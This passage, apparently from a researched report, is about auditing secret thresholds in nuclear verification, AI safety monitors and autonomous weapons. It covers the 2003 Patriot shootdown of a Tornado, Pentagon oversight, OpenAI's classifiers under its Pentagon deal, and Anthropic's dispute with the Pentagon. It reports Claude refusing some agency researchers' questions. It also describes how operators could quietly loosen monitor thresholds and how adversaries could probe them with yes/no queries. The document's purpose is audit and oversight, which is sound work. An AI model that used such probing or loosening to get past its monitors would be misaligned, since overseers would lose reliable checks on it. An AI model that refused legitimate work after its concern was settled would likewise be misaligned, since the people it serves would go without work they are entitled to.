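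Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors and hosts should agree on detailed procedures before a visit, because a host who has to decide on the spot will tend to refuse. They also distinguished trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Inspectors who get on well with their hosts can mistake trust for confidence.

Both sides can build trust in an instrument by testing it on unclassified plutonium samples, where they can read the full measurements and compare them with the lights. For an American instrument built between 2005 and 2008, the designers bought ordinary parts without telling the suppliers what they were for and chose at random which ones to use, which makes it harder for anyone to plant a rigged part.

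Random choice also works for whole instruments. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspectors supply $n$ copies. The host takes apart all but two, which the two sides then use interchangeably in the inspection. If the inspectors had rigged two copies, the probability that the host would leave exactly those two intact is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

For ten copies, this is about 2%. But the formula assumes that the inspectors need both rigged copies. If a single leak would be enough, one rigged copy among ten would go undetected 20% of the time, so the host might insist on more copies. In Philippe and colleagues' test, the host makes the detectors, and the inspectors choose which ones to use and can take the others home to test.

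### A passport for every warhead

Even a perfect instrument checks only the warhead in front of it. To follow warheads between inspections, Perry and Zhukov propose a "Warhead Passport", a sealed record of everything that happens to a warhead:

1. When the host moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it records the time, place, operation, components and people involved.
2. It sends the other country a commitment to this record, with a zero-knowledge proof that the event follows the treaty's rules.
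3. Each record also contains the previous commitment for the same warhead, so the host can't rewrite the history later without breaking the chain.
4. At agreed intervals, the other country picks some commitments and asks the host to reveal particular entries, such as the location.

The commitments don't show which warhead they concern or how many warheads there are. Because the host commits to each entry separately, it can reveal the location without revealing the rest. If the United States repairs a warhead at Pantex, for example, Russia receives one commitment when the warhead goes out of service and another when the repair is finished. Russia can later ask for the operation, the location and the link to the earlier record, and check the answers against the commitments.

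The rules have to allow for accidents. In Perry and Zhukov's example, a Russian train carrying a warhead should take between 72 and 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by 24 hours. Russia can't prove that it followed the rule, so it marks the event as an exception and explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the system uses an American and a Russian one side by side. The combination protects better against forgery than against leaks, because a cheat would have to defeat both functions to forge a record, but the secret would be exposed if either function revealed its input.

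On Perry and Zhukov's hardware, each proof took more than four minutes to prepare, about 33 minutes to produce, and less than 25 milliseconds to check. They consider a treaty with 10,000 updates a day, for which the two countries would together need about 260 such computers running constantly, a number that governments can afford.

The system assumes that each country's internal database is accurate. Perry and Zhukov argue that countries have good reasons to keep it accurate, because errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons, and satellites and spies might expose false records. But a warhead that a country never entered would have no passport, and all the proofs would still be valid. Before using the system, the two countries must also agree on the rules, exchange keys and commit to their existing warheads. For these reasons, the passport would supplement inspections on the ground.

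### What carries over to a secret threshold

In an attribute check, the measurement is secret but the criterion can be public. The inspectors know that the limit is 2 kg, but not how much plutonium the warhead contains. When auditors test a safety monitor, they know the test case, but the threshold that determines the outcome is secret. Some checks, though, follow the warhead pattern more closely:

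| Check | What is compared | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute check | The warhead's plutonium (secret) | More than 2 kg (public) |
| Template matching | The warhead's fingerprint (secret) | The reference fingerprint (secret) |
| Audit against a public approved band | The threshold of 62 (secret) | 55 to 65 (public) |
| Blind test of the monitor | The auditors' test case (known to them) | The threshold of 62 (secret) |

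A program that compares the threshold with a public band and shows only "inside" or "outside" is an information barrier. The operator may fear that it leaks the threshold, and the auditors may fear that it reports "inside" regardless of the threshold. Designing the program together helps with both fears. Software also has an advantage over a radiation detector, because both sides can compare hashes to confirm that a copy is exact. They need to choose randomly between duplicates mainly for the hardware.

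Auditors should also choose for themselves, at random, which of the operator's live servers to examine, as inspectors do when they pick the reference warhead from those in service. The operator should commit to its threshold before it sees the test cases, just as the host prepares its detectors before it knows where they will go.

A public limit gives the host a loophole that a secret threshold is meant to close. The 2 kg limit in a treaty is hard to hide from the host, who has to agree to it and approve the instrument. A safety monitor's adversary doesn't have to agree to anything, so the operator can keep the threshold secret from them. But a threshold is harder to keep secret than a weapon design, because a few yes/no answers can reveal the threshold but very little of the design.

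The blank result is less useful for thresholds because it shows only that two things are the same. The marble test could show that this year's threshold equals last year's, but to show that it lies between 55 and 65, the operator needs a range proof or a trusted program.

Seals also work better for warheads than for thresholds. Inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened a sealed container, but an operator can change a threshold from 62 to 70 and back within seconds. A passport for thresholds would help by linking each change to the previous one, but an operator could leave out a change just as a country could leave out a warhead.

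An operator can show the threshold to a vetted auditor, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from showing a warhead's design to inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons.

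## Hidden thresholds in autonomous weapons and who checks them now

Autonomous weapons also depend on thresholds, and armed forces keep most of these secret. In a weapon, an alarm means the system has identified something as a target. A false alarm can kill a friendly pilot or a civilian, and a miss can let an enemy missile through.

### Where weapons have thresholds

An air-defence radar follows each object as a "track" and compares its speed, height, direction and other features with stored criteria. If the track meets all the criteria for a type of missile, the system displays it as one. Broader criteria catch more missiles, but also more aircraft that fly like missiles.

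A drone that recognises targets in camera images works more like the invented monitor. It scores each object, for example at 92% confidence that it is a tank, and may attack only if the score reaches a set threshold. Commanders can also limit where the drone may search and for how long. These limits affect how many civilians it might encounter, so they can matter as much for safety as the threshold.

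Commanders who plan air strikes may also use a casualty cut-off, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had let mid-ranking officers order strikes in Gaza that put up to 20 civilians at risk. A strike below the cut-off can still be unlawful, because the laws of war forbid attacks that would harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage.

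A cut-off applies to the planners' estimate of deaths, which may be wrong. If their method predicts only half the deaths that occur, a cut-off of 30 lets officers approve strikes that kill nearly 60 people. An auditor would therefore have to check the cut-off and also compare past estimates with the deaths that followed.

Armed forces have a specific reason to hide each of these settings:

| Setting | What an enemy who knew it could do |
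|---|---|
| Criteria for classifying a track | Fly a missile so that it fails one of the criteria |
| Confidence needed to attack | Camouflage vehicles until they score just below it, or build decoys that score above it |
| Limits of area and time | Keep vehicles outside the area, or hide them until the search ends |
| Casualty cut-off value | Keep enough civilians near a target that a strike needs senior approval |

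The case for secrecy is stronger for autonomous weapons than for most civilian monitors, because an enemy state has engineers, money and a great deal to gain from learning the threshold. But the threshold may not stay secret for long, because an army that captures a working drone can show it one camouflaged vehicle after another until it stops reacting.

The casualty cut-off is also a policy decision, since it determines how many civilian deaths an officer of a given rank may risk. Legislators have a good claim to know that number, even if it must be kept secret from the enemy.

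### The Tornado that a computer took for a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a missile from an American Patriot air-defence battery hit it, killing the pilot and navigator.

The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight towards them. The system sent the radio signal used to identify aircraft and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

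The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry, which investigated alongside the US Army. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it started its descent. The board concluded that they should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

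The criteria were one of several contributory factors. Other safeguards could have saved the Tornado, but they failed too:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not show |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
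| The crew's judgement | Training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile |
| Flight routes | The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |

The board was certain that a reply to the encrypted signal, the first safeguard, would have prevented both the classification and the attack. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing.

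The crew fired this missile, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But they had little information beyond what the computer showed them, and only a minute to question it. An autonomous weapon using the same criteria would have had no crew to question it.

Eleven days after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot shot down an American jet. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register's (2004) report on the British findings.

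### Why broad criteria are dangerous in a crowded sky

The number of friendly aircraft that match the criteria for an enemy missile depends on how many are flying. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted in 2005 that the war had involved about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. In a hypothetical case, broad criteria that matched 90% of those missiles and one in 1,000 of those flights would classify about eight missiles and 41 friendly aircraft as threats. About five out of six objects shown as missiles would then be friendly aircraft.

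Now suppose tighter criteria match 80% of missiles and one in 10,000 friendly flights. They would flag about seven missiles and four friendly aircraft. Most of the flagged friendly aircraft would identify themselves in either case, but with the broad criteria ten times as many would depend on their identification signal to avoid being shot down.

If the enemy had fired thousands of missiles and the coalition had flown little, the broad criteria might have been the better choice. That is why the board objected to criteria written for missiles worldwide. It also means a simple compliance check would probably have found nothing wrong. The summary does not suggest that anyone had changed the criteria without approval or applied them unequally. The criteria themselves were at fault, and auditors could have discovered this only by testing them against the flights and threats expected in Iraq.

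### What the public learned and when

The ministry published its findings on 14 May 2004, almost 14 months after the two deaths. On the same day Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the "wide classification criteria" had contributed to the accident. The public learned that the criteria were too broad, but the published account doesn't give the speeds, heights or angles that made a track count as a missile.

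The document has no blacked-out passages. The Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* (2003) explains that documents of this type summarise full inquiries in non-technical language, so this one never had to include the technical details. The Ministry also withheld information for a reason other than security, stating in *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed* that it would release no further details at the request of both families.

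The summary doesn't mention whether anyone had questioned the criteria before the war, but at least one of the other weaknesses was already known. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the encrypted identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Exercises like these are of little use as tests unless someone is required to act on the results.

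The British inquiry could not change the setting it criticised, because the Patriot belonged to the US Army. The board made 12 recommendations. The summary lists five, none of which is to tighten the criteria. The five include giving two American boards the full British report and having British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

Militaries that keep a rule secret from the enemy still have to make it known to allies. Friendly pilots, like honest loan applicants, need to adapt to the rule, and a planner who knew which descents looked like a missile attack could have sent them home by another route. It is unclear from the summary whether the British planners knew.

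### Who checks a weapon before it goes into use

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed in February 2026, cites the directive's 25 January 2023 version.

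Under the directive, testers must establish that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from its operator. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work. The directive doesn't set a minimum confidence level or a maximum error rate, so the people who apply it have to decide what is good enough.

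Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent, and some defensive systems are exempt, including weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attacks while an operator supervises them. Patriot batteries on that duty seem to qualify for the exemption, so the senior review might not cover the kind of weapon that destroyed the Tornado. The testing rules would still apply to them.

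Military lawyers carry out a separate check. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including the United Kingdom, to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A reviewer can ask how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a military truck, and how its designers chose the confidence level. But the law sets no acceptable error rate, and states don't have to publish their reviews. It is also unclear whether a software update that only lowers a threshold makes a weapon "new" enough to need another review.

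The third check is closest to an audit. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge its tests. A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on it to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He considered many of its functions redundant and expected the reorganisation to save more than $300 million a year. Some of that work may have duplicated the military services' own tests, but the services have a conflict of interest because they are testing weapons they want.

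Testing thresholds properly takes many people. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a drone mistakes at most 1% of civilian vehicles for targets, testers need 299 cases without a mistake. To show it separately for each of ten combinations of terrain and weather, they need 2,990.

A GAO review found that Pentagon testing policies largely did not reflect some practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

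### What officials told GAO about monitoring

A weapon that passes its tests can still perform worse when the enemy changes its camouflage or the fighting moves to different terrain, so someone has to keep monitoring its error rates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviewed how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI.

The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.

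Those three of the ten systems may still be monitored, since some of the projects were at an early stage when the survey took place between June and August 2025. GAO also warned that its ten cases can't represent the rest, so the result doesn't show that 30% of all Pentagon AI projects have this problem. A "yes" is also weak evidence, because it records what an official expected, and an official can expect monitoring without knowing what error rate would make anyone withdraw the system.

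Six of the ten offices had identified risks in using their system in the field. The four that had not may be more worrying, since an office that has examined a target recogniser closely should be able to name at least one way it could fail. Four respondents also said that none of their project's requirements matched the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. The tenets, which call for real-time monitoring among other things, come from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR the memo was not a department instruction.

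More encouragingly, all ten parts of the department had taken at least one step to govern their project, and nine had created or begun creating oversight bodies.

Few people could help them. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council where parts of the department compare experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

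Hegseth defended the priority on speed in January 2026, arguing that for the foreseeable future, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The argument has some force, since a country that fields a good air-defence system a year late may lose people to missiles in the meantime. It is a much weaker reason not to monitor weapons already in use, because monitoring need not delay their deployment.

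Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to understand a system's limits and recognise when not to defer to it. The Patriot crew's training had encouraged them to defer to the system.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible AI", which, according to GAO, is now using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That brought the Pentagon into conflict with companies that set such limits.

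### OpenAI's classifiers at the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines. Nobody may use the company's technology for mass surveillance within the United States, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

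To enforce these limits, OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, never on a weapon or other device in the field. It controls the safety systems around them and keeps its own staff with security clearances involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

These classifiers are safety monitors operated by OpenAI. Unusually, they have to check the requests of OpenAI's own customer, the Pentagon, which would be the adversary if it wanted to cross a red line. "Independently" here means that OpenAI doesn't have to take the Pentagon's word, not that anyone independent of OpenAI checks the classifiers.

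The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than its red line on weapons. It bars the Pentagon from letting the models direct autonomous weapons on their own, but only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may permit some uses that the red line rules out.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. That protects the current standard but doesn't make it stricter. OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the deal doesn't allow. This is convincing for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but less so for one that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could in principle choose a target and send it to the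 drone.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the agreement. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from private companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The new wording did not cover autonomous weapons.

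Violations of that red line would be hard to detect even with a good classifier. Suppose a user sends the model an aerial photograph and asks it to list every armoured vehicle. The request looks the same whether an analyst will study the list or a computer will pass it straight to a drone. A classifier that reads only requests and answers can't reliably tell these cases apart. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to if they know which systems the model is connected to, so for weapons they may be a more important safeguard than the classifiers.

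### What happened to a company that refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about who may set such limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", and the company objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he formally did so on 3 March 2026. The designation lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using the company's products in Pentagon work.

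Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the results. In August, a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

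In the second case, the Pentagon was concerned about false alarms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court found this fear reasonable and held that the law did not require Anthropic to have hostile intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

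This is a serious argument against monitors that a supplier runs. A soldier can't appeal to a company's reviewers in the middle of a battle, and a 1% false alarm rate that would annoy an office worker might lead to deaths there. But the argument depends on a rate that someone could measure. An agency's experience with one set of refused questions is weak evidence of how often a model would refuse urgent requests in the field. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Anthropic had also resolved the refusals that the court cited.

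The court also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence its model through training and, in theory, through updates. OpenAI's agreement depends on a similar ability, since the company promises to keep updating its classifiers. The ruling doesn't apply to OpenAI, and the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards by contract. Even so, AI companies now know that a safeguard that blocks military work can become a reason to exclude them.

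Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider, arguing in a brief quoted by MeriTalk that no company can keep its promise to develop products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Under that pressure, an operator could quietly raise a classifier's secret threshold until the customer stops complaining, and still truthfully say that its classifiers are running. OpenAI has said that it opposes Anthropic's designation, and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

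The case is not over. On 18 November, the government asked the full appeals court to reject Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Whether anyone outside can audit the classifiers

In its account of the agreement, OpenAI doesn't mention an outside auditor or give a miss rate, false alarm rate or approved band for the classifiers. It also doesn't say whether the Pentagon may see their thresholds. The Pentagon plans a working group on AI and national security that will include AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, but these are the suppliers and the customer rather than independent auditors. If OpenAI found a violation, it could end the contract, and the public might never learn why.

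The evaluators who now work inside OpenAI could in theory do this job, but their first phase focuses on models in training and internal use. GAO can question the Pentagon and read classified records, and it is more independent than any assessor a company chooses. But its October review covered the Pentagon's own principles and projects. Congressional committees can also demand classified briefings, though a briefing based on the company's figures would not test the threshold.

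Auditing these classifiers would be harder than auditing a bank's alerts, because the auditor would have to look for misses among real requests that raised no alarm, and those requests could reveal military plans. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to require auditors to hold a security clearance. But if the Pentagon alone grants clearances, it controls who may check whether it has kept to the agreement.

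## Which audit methods could work for autonomous weapons

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) examines how to enforce a ban on weapons that attack without a human decision. A drone under human control may already be able to find, track and rank targets by itself, so making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting. Armed forces would consider software inspections far too intrusive, and a clean result would hold only until somebody installed the next version. Inspecting a drone's threshold would have the same weakness, because the army could load a different one later that day.

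### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann, who wrote for a group of researchers called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking attacks afterwards instead. Their scheme is for weapons that a person controls from a console:

1. The console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands it received, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
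2. The army keeps the part of this recording that runs up to and includes the command to attack.
3. A device at the console computes the hash of that part and stores it with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, it has a public design.
4. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also detects the shot and stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data.
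5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes.
6. If someone later alleges an illegal attack, the organisation asks the army for the recording, computes its hash and compares the two.

The army keeps its secrets to itself until the last step. Someone who broke into the treaty organisation's database would find only meaningless strings of characters.

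To see how the scheme catches a forgery, take the shortest possible record: a single character, 1 if a person ordered the attack and 0 if nobody did. Computers commonly store these characters as 00110001 and 00110000, which differ in one bit. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of 0 begins with 5feceb66 and the hash of 1 begins with 6b86b273. If the inspectors have already copied the first hash, an army that changes its 0 to a 1 will hand over a record that doesn't match. (A record this short would also need a random number to hide it, as in a commitment.)

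If the recording's hash matches the one stored in the glass box, that proves nobody has altered the recording since the box stored the hash. The two times show that a command preceded the shot, and the console's hash on the weapon shows that the console and the weapon were in contact.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. An army could also order a soldier to press the button whenever the computer picked a target, and the recording would show a human command every time. The scheme reveals even less about the threshold. If the software marks an object as a tank at 60% confidence and the operator trusts it, the record will show a valid human command whether or not 60% was a sensible threshold.

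Altmann (2024) returned to the idea in *Verification Is Possible* and added a timetable. Watching attacks as they happen would interfere with military operations and could give the enemy useful information, so the treaty organisation would ask for recordings months later, though probably not much more than a year. It would choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks would send its data to the control station beforehand, and the station would store both hashes, which leaves no box on the weapon to confirm the final moments.

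Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. But eleven years after the original proposal, he still listed building and testing the boxes as future work, along with a systematic study of how states might cheat. A state could, for example, use a weapon that has no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but inspectors would still need an independent count of attacks. They could compare the number of hashes with the number of missiles missing from the army's stores.

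### Evidence from the battlefield

*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also favours checks after use, but many of the checks it proposes don't depend on the army's records. A weapon that responds faster than any human could may be autonomous. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events may be too, since operators would struggle to coordinate so many. But drones following a route programmed in advance can look similar even if they didn't choose their targets.

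Investigators can learn more from wreckage. Russia and Ukraine have both built and used more than a million drones and lose many of them. If a recovered drone has no way to receive commands, it probably operated autonomously. The absence of a specialised AI chip is strong evidence that a drone didn't choose its own targets, but finding one proves little, because the chip may only help guide the drone to a target that a person selected. Kallenborn also warns that sophisticated military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that investigators may have no reference copy of the software for comparison.

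These signs can help to establish whether a weapon was autonomous, but they don't reveal its threshold, because a drone reacts just as fast with a threshold of 70 as with one of 92. To learn the threshold, investigators would have to extract the settings from a recovered drone or show it test objects until it reacted, which is also what an enemy would do. Investigators also usually get the evidence from the army that shot the drone down, which has an interest in the result. A hash of the approved software, deposited before the war, would help them detect a planted or altered program.

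### Inspecting only part of a weapon

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that software inspection can be partial. A drone consists of many subsystems, so inspectors who want to know whether a computer can fire its weapon don't need to read the code that manages its fuel.

Mittelsteadt would therefore divide the drone into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. The inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, and they trace where the firing mechanism gets its instructions. A short program between the zones, called a checkpoint, blocks unauthorised instructions. It might accept target coordinates from a quarantine zone but accept the instruction to fire only from a human operator.

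The same division could help with a threshold, although Mittelsteadt doesn't discuss this. The program that recognises targets would stay closed and send its score to the checkpoint, which would compare it with the threshold. Inspectors could read the checkpoint's code while the threshold stayed hidden. But an army could leave the threshold at 92 and alter the closed program to add ten points to every score, which would have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 82, so inspectors would still have to test the whole weapon.

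Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, that checkpoints may slow a weapon down, and that opening code to inspectors increases the risk of hacking. New designs could include the zones from the start, but states would have to agree to them first.

Mittelsteadt suggests checking hardware for AI chips when armies refuse any software inspection. The test is crude because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones. He recommends it as a first pass.

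A further group of methods is meant to reveal changes made after an inspection. They vary in how useful they would be for a threshold:

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the code | Inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it at later visits, or a device on the weapon sends them a new hash from time to time | The hash must cover the settings too, and a dishonest device could keep sending the old one |
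| Obfuscation | Inspectors receive a scrambled program that works normally but that people can't read | Anyone with the program can run it and find the score at which it reacts |
| Monitoring radiation | A sensor learns the electromagnetic signals that the computer normally gives off and reports unfamiliar ones | Changing 92 to 82 alters one number and may leave the signals almost the same |

Mittelsteadt considers hashing more secure than obfuscation, citing an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that an expert could unscramble the best obfuscated code of the time in about a day. The radiation method has better experimental support. In DARPA-funded research, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But a weapon's normal signals would change as it moved past power lines and radar jammers and as its circuits aged. If these changes caused frequent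 false alarms, inspectors would soon start ignoring the sensor.

### Cleared inspectors and trials on a range

A country's own auditors could check a weapon's threshold much as they would check a bank's. With security clearances and a legal right of access, they could read the setting, the change log and the test results. They should examine weapons in front-line units as well as in depots, because a unit under attack might change its settings without permission. If 100 of an army's 10,000 drones have an unapproved threshold, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

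Inspectors from a rival state can't carry out an audit that shows them the alarm threshold, because they would have a strong incentive to report it to their own army. Warhead inspectors face the same suspicion, but a warhead's design stays useful to a rival for decades, while a threshold loses most of its value once the inspected army replaces it.

Blind trials can measure what the setting does. Auditors place tanks, buses, ambulances and decoys of their choosing on a test range without telling the weapon's crew or manufacturer which is which. The drone carries no live warhead and logs each object it would have attacked.

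The sample can be much smaller than it looks. Suppose that the auditors drive 30 civilian vehicles past the drone ten times each and it never reacts. They have 300 results, but if the drone recognises a bus correctly once, it will probably do so again in the same light. A common correction for $m$ tests of each object, whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

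With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 results carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, so they support an upper bound of about 5% on the false alarm rate, not 1%. Testing different vehicles in different surroundings provides far more information than repeated passes.

A drone's software also has access to the drone's location, so it could apply a stricter threshold on the test range than elsewhere. The auditors can supply false coordinates during the trial. They should also record a hash of the software and settings so that others can later check whether the army used the same version in combat.

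The detailed results need as much protection as the threshold. A list of the camouflaged vehicles that the drone ignored would show others how to hide from it, so only the responsible authority should see the list.

### Commitments, sealed chips and joint computation

A commitment to a threshold suits a weapon because the army does the work before the drone takes off. The army can prove at its base that the committed threshold is in the approved band, and the drone needs no radio link to the auditors. Zero-knowledge proofs about a score can take seconds or minutes, which is too slow for a drone that has to react to a moving target, but the army can produce them later if someone disputes an attack. Such a proof would still not show that the stored image was genuine.

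Sealed hardware is more useful before launch than after it. A ground station could arm only the drones that attest to the approved software and settings. After launch, the enemy may capture a drone, and this happens often enough to plan for. If each drone has a 0.1% chance of being captured intact, an army that sends out 1,000 has about a 63% chance of losing at least one this way.

Anti-tamper technology offers limited help. It aims, by the Pentagon definition that Mittelsteadt quotes, to delay an attacker until the next generation of the technology has replaced the captured one. An army can replace thresholds much more often than it can replace drones, so it should load a threshold shortly before each mission and change it regularly. It should also give each drone its own signing key, so that an enemy who extracts one can't forge attestations for the rest. None of this helps if the captured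 drone still works, because the enemy can test it.

Joint encrypted computation would keep the threshold off the drone, but the drone would then have to contact other computers before every attack. In Karimi and colleagues' fastest tests, a round took 0.07 seconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers about two metres. An earlier protocol needed 19 seconds for the same rule, during which the drone would cover 570 metres. Even the faster protocol needs a connection, which the enemy will try to jam. A drone that lost the connection would have to hold fire or attack without the check.

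Allies could use the method when planning flights, when a delay of several minutes would hardly matter. The air force could enter its planned route, and the air-defence unit could enter its criteria for recognising missiles. Both would learn only whether any part of the route matched the criteria. If it did, the planners could choose another route. Such a check might have warned the British Tornado's planners in 2003. As in any audit, the air-defence unit should limit the number of questions.

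### From approval to inquiry

An army could combine commitments with glass boxes to let inspectors check a secret threshold after the army retires it. The following example is hypothetical but draws on these published ideas.

An army's drones may attack armoured vehicles within a set area without an order for each shot. The authority that approves the weapon allows thresholds from 90 to 96, and the army chooses 92.

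1. Before deployment, the army creates version 7 of its settings. It deposits commitments to the threshold and to the recognition program with an independent body, and proves in zero knowledge that the threshold is in the approved band.
2. Before each launch, the ground station checks that the drone carries version 7 and records the result.
3. On 14 May, a drone gives an object a score of 94 and attacks it. Just before impact it sends the image, score, time, position and version number to the ground station. The army keeps this record, and a glass box stores its hash.
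4. The independent body collects the hashes every month and compares their number with the number of drones the army has used up.
5. On 1 September, the army retires version 7 and introduces a new recognition program with a new threshold.
6. The following March, an inquiry looks into a report that the attack of 14 May hit a bus. The army hands over the record and opens its commitments.

The inquiry checks the record against its hash, checks 92 and the recognition program against the commitments, and runs the program on the stored image. It might find any of the following:

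| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
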